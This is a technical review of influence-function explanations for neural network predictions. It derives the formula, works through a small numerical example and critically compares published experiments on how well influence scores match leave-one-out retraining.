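# Reliability and stability of influence-function explanations for neural network predictions

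## What an influence function estimates

An influence function is a formula that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points were absent. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s, chiefly to find the observations with the largest effect on a regression. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to modern machine learning to explain predictions. It is now a standard tool for training data attribution, which scores training examples by how much each contributed to a given model output. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the scores for neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) found that the scores often differ from the measured effect of retraining the network without the example. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the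 Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) argued in response that the scores accurately estimate a slightly different quantity.

Users usually want to know which training examples are responsible for a prediction. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) adds related questions, such as whether the training data support a prediction at all and which parts of the data make it worse. The answers matter for debugging a model and cleaning its data and, as *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out, for crediting and paying data owners. Because "responsible" is too vague to compute, Koh and Liang replaced it with a counterfactual question about how the prediction would differ if the example had not been in the training set.

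### From removal to a formula

A model has parameters, adjustable numbers that a neural network may have by the million or the billion. Training is the search for good values. For each training example $z$ a loss $L(z,\theta)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $\theta$ does on that example, and training lowers the average over all $n$ examples:

$$J(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

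The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. At the lowest point of $J$, which has parameters $\theta^*$, every slope is zero. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $J$ at that point, and it describes the curvature of the training loss, or how quickly the slopes change as the parameters move. With a single parameter, the gradient is the slope of a curve and the Hessian is one number.

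The query, $z_q$, is the test example whose prediction needs explaining. The leave-one-out effect of a training example is the change in the loss on the query after retraining the model without that example. Measuring this effect for all $n$ training examples takes $n$ more training runs, which is impractical for a large model. The influence function estimates the effect using only the model already trained.

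The derivation treats removing an example $z$ as a gradual change in its weight. Let $\theta(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise the reweighted loss $J(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)$, where $\epsilon$ is the extra weight on $z$. At $\epsilon=0$ these are the original model's parameters. Each example has weight $1/n$ in $J$, so setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ gives the parameters of the model trained without $z$.

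The gradient of the reweighted loss must be zero at its minimum, whatever the value of $\epsilon$:

$$\nabla J(\theta(\epsilon))+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))=0.$$

Now differentiate with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term gives the Hessian times the rate at which the parameters move. The second gives $\nabla L(z,\theta(\epsilon))$, plus a piece that still carries a factor $\epsilon$ and so disappears at $\epsilon=0$. What remains is

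$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}+\nabla L(z,\theta^*)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

That is a rate of change. Multiplying it by $-1/n$ gives an estimate of the move that removal would cause:

$$\theta_{-z}-\theta^*\approx\frac{1}{n}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

The chain rule turns a small move in the parameters into a change in the loss on the query, through the query's own gradient. The result is the influence score:

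$$\mathcal{I}(z,z_q)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(z_q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*).$$

A training example therefore gets a large positive or negative score when its gradient is large and, after the inverse Hessian has reweighted the directions, points along or against the query's gradient. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as a measure of the other training points' resistance, since an example has more effect when it pushes the parameters in a direction that barely raises the loss on those points. In their model for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, leaving out the inverse Hessian would make every training image with the query's label count as helpful, because no pixel has a negative value, although many of those images are harmful.

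### Four numbers worked through

Suppose a model with one parameter $\theta$ is trained on the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x)^2$. The best $\theta$ is the mean, 4. The gradient for a number $x$ is $\theta-x$, and the Hessian is 1.

The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4. The influence-function estimate of the effect of removing 10 is its gradient, $4-10=-6$, divided by $n=4$, which is $-1.5$. The predicted mean is therefore 2.5. The actual mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is $-2$.

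The estimate falls short because the formula uses the Hessian, or curvature of the loss, over all four numbers. Removing 10 leaves only three quarters of that curvature, and $-1.5$ divided by 0.75 is exactly $-2$. The exact relation for leave-one-out changes in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) therefore uses the Hessian computed without the removed example. The error shrinks as the data grow. For the mean of a thousand numbers, the estimate would fall short by one part in a thousand.

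Suppose the query has the value 1. Its gradient is $4-1=3$, and the score of the training value 10 is $\tfrac14\times3\times(-6)=-4.5$. Removing 10 actually lowers the query loss from 4.5 to 0.5, a change of $-4$. The estimated change in loss is too large in size, even though the estimated move was too small, because the chain rule ignores how the loss flattens near its minimum.

| Number removed | Influence score | New mean | Leave-one-out effect |
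|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 4.67 | 2.22 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 4.33 | 1.06 |
| 10 | −4.5 | 2 | −4 |

None of the four scores is exact, but all have the right sign and they come in the right order.

### Signs and scales

In this report, a positive influence score means that removing a training example raises the loss on the query, so the example was helping. Hammoudeh and Lowd use the same convention. Some papers use the opposite sign, so a reader who compares scores across papers without checking can mistake the most helpful examples for the most harmful.

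Koh and Liang report the effect of adding weight to an example, which reverses the sign, and they omit the factor $1/n$. For the number 10 and the query 1, their formula gives 18 instead of $-4.5$. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) does the same, so a negative score means that the example is helpful. Sindlinger and colleagues use the sign for removal, and they note that this departs from Koh and Liang. They also omit $1/n$, and then rescale the gradients to unit length so that a few very large ones do not dominate. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) also keeps the sign for removal and drops $1/n$ from the final score.

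Basu and colleagues define the influence score with Koh and Liang's minus sign, but then describe the score divided by $n$ as the change in loss when a training point is removed. That expression needs another minus sign. A sign error reverses the ranking of training points, whereas omitting the factor $1/n$ doesn't change the ranking within one training set.

### What neural networks do to the assumptions

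Koh and Liang derive the formula for a model at the minimum of a loss that is twice differentiable and strictly convex in the parameters. Using the formula to estimate the effect of removing a whole example, rather than changing its weight infinitesimally, also requires the parameters to respond almost linearly to the change in weight.

A strictly convex loss surface is shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point. Logistic regression with weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) has a strictly convex loss. The loss surfaces of neural networks instead have many low points, flat valleys and directions that curve downwards, and common building blocks such as the ReLU activation function have a kink where no second derivative exists.

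If the loss has many minima, "the model trained without this example" can refer to more than one model. Warm-start retraining continues from the trained parameters with the example removed, while cold-start retraining repeats all of training from the original initialisation. Both reach the same parameters if the loss is strictly convex, but they may not in a neural network. The derivation tracks the minimum as it moves away from $\theta^*$, so it describes something much closer to a warm start. However, a user who asks what would have happened without an example probably has a cold start in mind.

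Convergence fails simply because developers stop training early to save computation or avoid overfitting. The gradient of $J$ is then not zero, so the derivation starts from a false equation. In the four-number example, suppose training had stopped at $\theta=5$. The formula then predicts that removing 10 moves the parameter by $-1.25$. Retraining from 5 on the numbers 1, 2 and 3 moves it by $-3$, to 2, but $-1$ of that comes from finishing the training on the original data. Bae and colleagues reasonably regard this part as a nuisance in the retraining experiment, since it has nothing to do with the removed example. A mismatch with retraining can therefore come from a flaw in the experiment used to check the estimate. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) lists the warm-start assumption and the lack of convergence as two large sources of error.

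Of these assumptions, the straight-line one is the least obviously violated, because one example among a million has a tiny weight. But the parameters can still move a long way if the loss surface is flat in the direction they are pushed. Basu and colleagues report that the gap between the straight-line estimate and the actual change in parameters widens in deeper networks, where they also measure sharper curvature. Removing many examples at once makes the assumption even harder to justify.

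### Inverting the Hessian

Each eigenvalue of the Hessian is the curvature along one direction, and inverting the matrix means dividing by each eigenvalue. Neural networks produce Hessians with zero, very small, and negative eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is zero, the inverse does not exist. Dividing by an eigenvalue of 0.001 multiplies the component of a vector along its direction by 1,000, and dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the component's sign.

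The usual fix is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the Hessian's diagonal and so raises every eigenvalue by $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.01$, the thousandfold multiplication drops to about ninetyfold. But damping also changes the estimate along directions whose eigenvalues were not too small. In the four-number example, a damping of 0.5 shrinks the predicted move from $-1.5$ to $-1$. Bae and colleagues show that damping is equivalent to a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. This penalty is part of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the alternative target they propose for influence functions. Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that there may be no ground truth to tune it against, and that the calculation can diverge when $\lambda$ is too small.

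Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which keeps the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs and drops the curvature of the model itself. For the usual losses it has no negative eigenvalues, but it can have zero eigenvalues, so it still needs damping. Hong and colleagues caution that the discarded part may carry useful information, though that part becomes small when the model fits its training examples almost perfectly.

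Size is a separate obstacle. A network with a million parameters, small by current standards, has a Hessian with a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it. They compute the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient once, and then need only a dot product with each training example's gradient. The solvers that approximate this product all rely on some shortcut:

- Conjugate gradient treats the inversion as the minimisation of a quadratic function and approaches the answer step by step, passing over the whole training set at each step.
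- LiSSA, a stochastic method, starts from a crude guess and corrects it repeatedly, using the curvature on a small random batch of examples each time.
- K-FAC ignores the interactions between a network's layers and approximates each layer's block of the Gauss-Newton Hessian by two much smaller matrices, which are cheap to invert.

To invert the number 0.5, for example, LiSSA's recursion starts at 1, then repeatedly multiplies by $1-0.5$ and adds 1, giving 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2. Real problems can need thousands of these steps, but LiSSA and conjugate gradient both approach the exact answer if they run long enough. K-FAC never does, because it approximates the matrix itself. A variant, EK-FAC, keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the eigenvalues.

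### Two meanings of "fragile"

Most tests of influence functions measure the correlation between the scores and some reference, such as the leave-one-out effects. Pearson correlation compares the values and is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman correlation compares only the ranks of the values.

The choice between Pearson and Spearman correlation can change how accurate influence scores appear. Suppose five examples have influence scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. If the measured effects are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 100, the Pearson correlation is 0.999 because the one huge value dominates, while the Spearman correlation is 0 because the other four are in reverse order. If the measured effects are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.725.

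Basu and colleagues think Spearman correlation is often the better choice, since users mostly want the influential examples in the right order. Bae and colleagues report both Spearman and Pearson. Neither measure detects a wrong scale, because multiplying every score by ten leaves the correlation unchanged. For the four numbers above, the Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.99, although the individual scores are off by between 0.3 and 1.25.

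Papers on influence functions use the word "fragile" for two problems. Basu and colleagues mostly use it to mean that the scores are inaccurate because they disagree with the results of retraining. The size of the disagreement depends on the network's depth and width, on weight decay and on the query. Other papers use "fragile" for scores that change when they should not, for instance after training with a new random seed or after someone slightly alters an input to scramble the ranking.

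Accuracy is agreement between influence scores and a stated reference quantity, and an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows whether the reference was a cold start, a warm start or the PBRF. Stability is agreement between scores computed before and after a change that should not matter, and measuring it requires no reference. *f-INE* (2025), for example, measures stability by the spread of each example's score over three training runs with different seeds, relative to the average score.

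An influence method can be stable without being reliable. A program that gave every example a score fixed in advance would be perfectly stable but useless. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) reports a milder case in models for tabular data, where influence functions and TracIn, a method that follows the loss through checkpoints saved during training, can each give reproducible rankings that still differ on which training tasks matter. An unstable method is harder to judge. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that the random seed can change an example's true influence, sometimes by a lot. An estimate that accurately tracked the leave-one-out effect would then have to change with the seed, so a low stability score would reflect the training process as much as the estimator.

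## Comparing the estimates with retraining after one example is removed

The most direct way to check influence scores is to compare them with measured leave-one-out effects for some training examples. Koh and Liang ran this test on three small models and found close agreement. Basu and colleagues ran it on a wider range of networks and often found poor agreement. Both groups used warm-start retraining.

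### Koh and Liang's three models

Koh and Liang started with a convex model, a ten-class logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and weight decay, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They arbitrarily picked a query that the model got wrong, took the 500 training images whose scores were largest in absolute value, and retrained without each one. The predicted and measured changes matched closely, even when a stochastic solver sampled only 50,000 images in total.

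Koh and Liang next trained a linear support vector machine to tell 1s from 7s. Its hinge loss falls in a straight line until an example is safely on the right side of the boundary, then stays at zero. Because a straight line has no curvature, the Hessian contains no information about how close an example lies to the kink where the loss reaches zero, and the formula considerably overestimated the effects. They then kept the trained model and used a smoothed hinge loss only to calculate the scores. Over the 100 most influential images, the scores' Pearson correlation with the retraining results was 0.95, and it was still 0.91 with a hundred times more smoothing.

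Koh and Liang (2017) fully retrained only one neural network, a small convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. To make repeated retraining practical, they used a tenth of MNIST and only 2,616 parameters. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, and another 500,000 lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Its Hessian had some zero or negative eigenvalues, so it was not positive definite, and they added a damping term of 0.01. They then removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn, retraining for 30,000 steps each time. The Pearson correlation between the estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.86.

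With 100 pairs, a correlation of 0.86 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.90, so chance does not explain the match. But the selection made the test easier. Choosing images by absolute score can include both helpful images, with large positive scores, and harmful ones, with large negative scores. If the two groups are equally large, an estimator that gets every sign right but orders the images at random within each group reaches a Spearman correlation of about 0.75. The network also had fewer parameters than training images, which is unusual for a modern network.

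The comparison is also harder when the model has not converged, because retraining continues the original training as well as removing the example. In an appendix, Koh and Liang analyze this case using a Newton step, a jump to the minimum of the quadratic curve that best fits the loss at the current parameters. They show that the step is the sum of two parts. The first part continues the unfinished training and is about the same whichever example is removed. The second is the influence-function estimate. In the four-number example stopped at $\theta=5$, the first part is the move of $-1$. Adding the same shift to every effect does not change the effects' correlation with the scores, so in this approximation stopping early should not spoil the test. The argument does not cover differences between retraining runs.

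Koh and Liang also offered indirect evidence. They used influence functions to alter training images imperceptibly to raise the loss on a chosen query, then retrained an image classifier that told dogs from fish. Changing one of the 1,800 training images per query flipped the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images that the classifier had originally got right. In a model of hospital readmissions, they removed most of the children from the training data to cause errors on children. The four children left in the training set had influence scores 30 to 40 times larger than those of the next most influential patients. Both models suit the formula, though. The readmission model was a logistic regression, and they trained only the top layer of the image classifier, which amounts to a logistic regression on fixed features.

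### Iris, with the exact Hessian

Basu and colleagues asked which other networks the small network's result would hold for. They began with a network that had one hidden layer of five units and about 40 parameters, small enough that they could invert its Hessian exactly, which rules out solver error. They trained it on the Iris dataset, which gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. Training ran for 60,000 steps, using the whole dataset at each step, and they retrained for 7,500 steps after each removal. For the test flower with the highest loss, they compared the influence scores with the actual effects of removal over the top 16.6% of training points.

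The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. The Hessian without weight decay was singular (at least one eigenvalue was zero), so Basu and colleagues had to add a damping of 0.001. Weight decay also adds a constant to every eigenvalue, but it is part of the training objective and so affects the retrained model too, whereas damping affects only the estimate. Along a flat direction, the inverse Hessian with a damping of 0.001 multiplies the gradient by 1,000, which plausibly explains why the estimated parameter changes differed much more from the measured ones in the network without weight decay.

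The correlation also fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as the network's width grew from 8 to 50 units, and it dropped considerably by a depth of eight layers. The mismatch between estimated and measured parameter changes grows with depth, as does the curvature, and was particularly large beyond five layers. Replacing the exact inverse with a stochastic solver lowered the correlations only slightly, though more in deeper networks.

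The effect of weight decay is far too large to be chance. The width result is less secure because it rests on at most 25 points, the top 16.6% of at most 150 flowers. With 25 points, a gap between 0.82 and 0.56 is about 1.7 standard errors. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and found no significant effect of width or depth.

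Theory also suggests that width alone is not the cause. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, studied two-layer networks with 10,000 to 80,000 hidden units. Networks this wide behave almost like kernel regression, a linear method that predicts from the similarity between inputs and has an exact formula for the effect of removing an example. Zhang and Zhang compared the formula's predictions with actual retraining on the 40 most influential training points. From the smallest width to the largest, the Spearman correlation rose from 0.93 to 0.97 on MNIST and from 0.86 to 0.96 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes.

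Their estimates came from the kernel formula, and the usual influence function did worse. The reason is visible in the two expressions that they derive for very wide networks with a squared loss. Let $r_q$ be the network's error on the query, $r$ its error on the training example, and $\tilde r$ the error that a network trained without the example would make on it. Let $\alpha$ be the weight of the example in the prediction for the query. Then

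$$\text{influence score}=\alpha\, r_q\, r,\qquad \text{leave-one-out effect}=\alpha\, r_q\,\tilde r+\tfrac12\alpha^2\tilde r^2.$$

The same expressions apply to the four-number example. For the training value 10 and the query 1, $\alpha$ is $\tfrac14$, $r_q$ is 3, $r$ is $-6$ and $\tilde r$ is $-8$, which gives a score of $-4.5$ and an effect of $-4$. Here $r$ and $\tilde r$ are close, but a wide network with weak regularisation fits its training examples almost exactly, so $r$ is nearly zero for all of them while $\tilde r$ may be large. The scores then shrink towards zero by a different factor for each example, which can change the ranking. Zhang and Zhang conclude that the usual method has low accuracy under weak regularisation, and that its accuracy also depends on how densely the training data cover the region around the example. This agrees with the weight-decay result of Basu and colleagues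 and suggests that regularisation matters more than width. Zhang and Zhang's theorems cover only two-layer networks in which training changes only the first layer, and the penalty is on distance from the initial parameters.

### Which examples, and which query

For their second experiment, Basu and colleagues returned to a network much like Koh and Liang's, with 2,600 parameters and trained on a tenth of MNIST. For each of several high-loss queries, they retrained it without the 100 top-scored training images, and separately without 100 images whose scores were at the 30th percentile.

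In the network with weight decay, the scores of the top-scored images agreed with retraining, as Koh and Liang had found, but the Spearman correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the query. The correlations were much lower for images at the 30th percentile of scores. Without weight decay, the correlations were poor for every query and both sets of images.

Basu and colleagues conclude that only the top scores are precise, but their result at the 30th percentile has another possible explanation. Images there have small scores that lie close together, so any randomness in the retraining can hide the differences between them. Even perfect estimates could then correlate weakly with the measured effects. If each measured effect is the true effect plus independent noise, that correlation is 0.995 when the standard deviation of the true effects is ten times that of the noise, and 0.10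 when it is a tenth.

Testing only the examples with the top scores can show that a high-scoring example does not matter, but it cannot find low-scoring examples that do, because the model is never retrained without them. Missing these examples may be the more serious error for someone who uses the scores to search a training set for the cause of a prediction.

The weight decay factor had to be set carefully. In this small network, the correlations began to fall once the factor exceeded 0.01, but in a deeper network, Basu and colleagues found that raising it from 0.03 to 0.075 lifted the Spearman correlation from 0.47 to 0.72 and reduced the curvature.

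### Deeper networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The largest set of comparisons covers six architectures. Besides the small convolutional network, Basu and colleagues tested LeNet, an early network with 44,000 parameters, and the much deeper VGG and ResNet families, whose names include the number of layers. For each network, they chose the test image with the highest loss and one with a median loss. They removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, retraining each time for 6% of the original number of steps. Where they used weight decay, it was 0.001. Each cell below gives the Pearson correlation and then the Spearman correlation.

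| Dataset | Network | Highest-loss query, weight decay | Median-loss query, weight decay | Highest-loss query, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small CNN | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| MNIST | LeNet | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.12 |
| MNIST | VGG13 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.18 | 0.38 / 0.31 |
| MNIST | ResNet-50 | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
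| CIFAR-10 | VGG13 | 0.67 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.63 | 0.79 / 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG14 | 0.61 / 0.59 | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.75 / 0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.14 |

Basu and colleagues conclude that the estimates are accurate for shallow networks but often erroneous for deep ones, and that weight decay is important for some architectures and datasets. The MNIST results mostly fit that summary. On both queries, the estimates do well for the small network and badly for ResNet-50. But for LeNet, which is shallow, the Spearman correlation is only 0.29 on the median query.

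On CIFAR-10, the estimates for VGG13 have a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the retraining results on both queries, higher than for either VGG13 or LeNet on MNIST. VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 all do better without weight decay, the reverse of the result on Iris. Basu and colleagues attribute the better CIFAR-10 figures to the networks having fewer parameters relative to the difficulty of the data. They suggest that results may vary between architectures because the loss surfaces differ in shape or because each architecture needs its own weight decay, but they did not test either hypothesis.

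Several things change together in these comparisons. A deeper network usually has more parameters, and the large networks also needed the stochastic solver, which has its own scaling and damping settings. The low correlations for ResNet-50 could come from the formula, the solver, the damping or the retraining, and there is no way to tell which from the correlation alone. Training LeNet on MNIST with four optimisers gave a Pearson correlation of 0.72 ± 0.04 and a Spearman correlation of 0.56 ± 0.11, so the result also depends somewhat on the optimiser.

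Basu and colleagues then trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which divides similar photographs into 100 classes, and computed scores for three high-loss queries and two near the median. The scores correlated poorly with the results of retraining. A separate test with eight queries, drawn from four levels of test loss, gave a Pearson correlation of 0.91 and a Spearman correlation of 0.78 for the small MNIST network. A similar test of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 gave 0.15 and 0.11.

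Basu and colleagues also inspected the training images ranked as most influential. For an aeroplane in CIFAR-10, the top five were all aeroplanes. For a bird, two of the five belonged to other classes, including deer. They note that such an inspection shows whether an explanation is plausible to a person, not whether it is faithful to the model. A deer may well have influenced the prediction for the bird, and only retraining could show that it did not.

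### ImageNet

ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, and Basu and colleagues doubted from the start whether removing one could measurably change a model. They trained a ResNet-50 to 92.302% top-5 accuracy, the share of test images for which the correct class was among its five best guesses. They chose two test images at random, a kit fox and a gila monster, and estimated every training image's influence on each. They removed each of the 50 top-scored images in turn and retrained for two more passes over the data, about 5% of the original training time. The Pearson and Spearman correlations between the estimates and the retraining results were all below 0.15.

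The retrained models varied a lot, so Basu and colleagues checked the reference by training the original model for two more passes with no image removed. Accuracy barely changed, rising to 92.336%, but the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. The kit fox had a loss of 2.634 and the gila monster only 0.081, so the large fall must have been the kit fox's, a drop of about a quarter. Two extra passes could therefore change the loss by more than removing one image would.

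A large shift would not distort the comparison if it were the same in all 50 retrained models, as Koh and Liang's Newton-step argument assumes, but part of it can differ between runs. Two models that continue training from the same point on identical data can end with different losses on a query because their batches are random. Basu and colleagues did not measure this variation by retraining several times on the full data, so their ImageNet result gives little information about the accuracy of the estimates. They suggest that removing groups of images might give a more reliable reference for such large models.

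### How precise each correlation is

The correlation between two unrelated lists of $n$ numbers has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. For 40 training images that is 0.16, so uninformative scores would produce a correlation between $-0.31$ and $0.31$ in 95% of tests. Basu and colleagues report twelve Spearman correlations for MNIST networks with weight decay, and seven are below 0.31. None of these seven can be distinguished from zero, or reliably from one another. The 50 images in the ImageNet test give a similar margin of error, so a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true one of 0.4.

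Differences between two correlations are even harder to establish, because both numbers are uncertain. On the highest-loss MNIST query, the small network's 0.87 is clearly better than ResNet-50's 0.22, a difference of nearly five standard errors. LeNet's drop on CIFAR-10 from 0.69 with weight decay to 0.09 without it is also clear, at more than three. Other networks improve without weight decay, but ResNet-18's rise from 0.42 to 0.69 is only 1.7 standard errors, and the two VGG networks' gains are below one. These improvements are too uncertain to show that weight decay harms the estimates on CIFAR-10, but they do count against any general rule that it helps.

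These calculations treat the 40 images as a random sample of the training set, which they are not, and they ignore the choice of query. Each correlation in the table comes from a single query, and on the small MNIST network, changing only the query moved the Spearman correlation from 0.92 to 0.38. Only testing more queries, rather than more training images, would reduce this source of error.

### Separating poor estimates from noisy retraining

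A low correlation can mean that the scores are wrong or that the measured effects are mostly noise. One way to tell is to run the leave-one-out retraining twice with different random seeds and correlate the two sets of effects. *A Versatile Influence Function for Data Attribution with Non-Decomposable Loss* (2024) uses this correlation as a reference upper limit. On one small network dataset, where the model learns a numerical description of each node, its influence scores have a Pearson correlation of only 0.407 with retraining, but two retraining runs have a correlation of only 0.419 with each other. On another dataset, Mediamill, the corresponding correlations are 0.823 and 0.999. The Mediamill scores therefore have clear room for improvement despite their higher correlation with retraining, while the scores on the network dataset are already close to the limit.

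The limit is a little too strict for some purposes because it describes how well one noisy measurement predicts another. A noise-free estimate of the average effect could correlate more strongly with a single retraining run, up to the square root of the agreement between runs. For an agreement of 0.419, that maximum is about 0.65, so a score of 0.407 may still fall well short of the best possible. Basu and colleagues report no such comparison for any of their networks, so it is unclear how far their low correlations fall below the maximum for those networks.

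Averaging over many runs reduces the noise. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on the UCI Concrete dataset and removed single examples. With single runs, the predicted and measured outputs had a correlation close to zero, because the differences between removals were tiny compared with the spread between seeds. When they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 90%. The noise calculation above gives similar results. If true effects vary a tenth as much as the noise, perfect estimates correlate with a single run at 0.10 and with the average of 400 runs at 0.89.

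The experiment's estimates came from unrolled differentiation, which follows the example's effect through every step of training and is usually more accurate than an influence function. The experiment therefore shows that a near-zero leave-one-out correlation does not necessarily mean an estimator has failed, but it does not show that influence functions would have done as well on the same data.

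*LoRIF* (2026) applies the averaging to influence functions for a language model, GPT2-small. To avoid selecting examples by their scores, it draws 50 training sequences at random from a set of 1,024 before calculating any scores. It repeats the experiment with 50 seeds. Each seed requires training one model on the full training set and 50 models with one sequence removed from each, for a total of 2,550 training runs. Models with the same seed share initial parameters and data order, and removing a sequence shortens only the batch that contained it. The test averages the scores and the effects of removal over the seeds, then computes the Spearman correlation between them for each of 487 queries.

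The mean correlation was 0.36 for an existing method, LoGRA, and 0.40 for the method that *LoRIF* introduces. Both methods compress the gradients to save storage and use a damped curvature matrix. These correlations are modest, but they come from randomly chosen examples, and ranking those is a harder test than ranking the 40 most influential. The 95% intervals are narrow, about ±0.01, because there are so many queries, but they don't account for the choice of the 50 sequences, which is the same for every query. Without a noise ceiling for the averaged effects, it is also unclear how much of the shortfall from 1 comes from the estimates and how much from noise that remained after averaging over 50 seeds.

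The computation required limits the use of leave-one-out retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues consider it infeasible for large language models, and they describe the effect of removing one example as highly sensitive to randomness in retraining. The 2,550 runs for GPT2-small covered fewer than 5% of a very small training set.

Averaging over seeds also changes the question. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes between predicting how a new model would behave after training from scratch on different data and predicting how one specific model would have behaved. Averaging perfect predictions for specific models over seeds would give perfect predictions for new models, but an average does not determine the individual cases. Someone who asks why a deployed model made a particular prediction is asking about that specific model.

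Retraining noise is avoidable when the question is about one particular training run. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) fixes the initial parameters and the order of the data, and its retraining checks resume from a saved state of the optimiser. Two runs then differ only in how the training data are weighted, so the measured effect is the quantity that the scores are meant to predict. The result applies only to that training run, so a developer deciding whether to delete an example before training the next model still needs the average over runs.

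## A repeat of the fragility experiments and the dispute over how to measure accuracy

Epifano and colleagues suspected that the tests, rather than the influence scores, caused much of the fragility that Basu and colleagues had reported. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each setting and found no loss of accuracy as the networks grew. They also ran larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 10 times each, where the correlation between influence scores and retraining results fell sharply. They attribute the disagreement on Iris partly to the original study's lack of repeats and statistical tests. They also argue that Spearman correlation and warm-start retraining are unsound ways to measure accuracy in large networks.

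### Fifty runs per setting on Iris

One set of runs used networks with a single hidden layer of varying width, and another used networks with five units in every layer and a varying number of layers.

Epifano and colleagues added two techniques that might make a network less sensitive to its random starting point. Stochastic weight averaging replaces the final parameters with the average of the parameters at several points during training. A Bayesian neural network learns a mean and a variance for each weight instead of a single value, and its loss includes a regularising penalty that keeps the weights close to a prior assumption.

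They tested the results with a one-way analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups of runs with the variation within each group. Its p-value is the probability of seeing at least that much variation between groups if their true averages were equal. They reported no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation, with all p-values above 0.5. But they agreed with Basu and colleagues that regularisation makes the estimates more accurate. Weight averaging helped networks without weight decay and made little difference to the others. The Bayesian networks had the highest correlations.

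Basu and colleagues had partly blamed the errors in deeper networks on sharper curvature, so Epifano and colleagues also measured the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian when they repeated the experiments. They report in the text that this eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, and they reject curvature as the cause because the correlation did not fall. But in the caption to their plot of the eigenvalues, they report that the analysis of variance showed no difference for any model. If the caption is right, the networks differed too little in curvature to test the explanation.

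### How closely the repeat follows the original

The repeat keeps the dataset, the query and the training schedule, but it changes both the scores and the retraining.

| Iris experiment | Basu and colleagues | Epifano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Runs per setting | Not stated | 50 |
| Parameters in the scores | Whole network | Last layer only |
| Inverse Hessian | Exact, with a stochastic solver for comparison | Stochastic solver |
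| Damping | 0.001, for the network without weight decay | 0.01 |
| Parameters retrained | Whole network | Top layer only |
| Training examples removed | Top 16.6% by influence, at most 25 | The 40 with the highest training loss |

The restriction to the last layer matters most. If the hidden layers stay fixed, retraining the top layer amounts to logistic regression on the outputs of the last hidden layer, so the loss is convex at any depth. A network with eight hidden layers of five units has 253 parameters, but only 18 are in the top layer, the same number as in a network with one hidden layer. Adding depth therefore changes the top layer's inputs but doesn't make the retraining problem larger or less convex. Influence functions should work about equally well at every depth in such a test, so the finding doesn't contradict a loss of accuracy in networks whose layers all change.

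Width is a slightly harder case because a wider hidden layer gives the top layer more parameters. With 50 hidden units, the top layer has 153 parameters, more than the number of flowers in the dataset, so without weight decay its loss can have flat directions. The stronger damping helps by limiting the inverse Hessian's scaling factor along a flat direction to 100, compared with 1,000 in the original.

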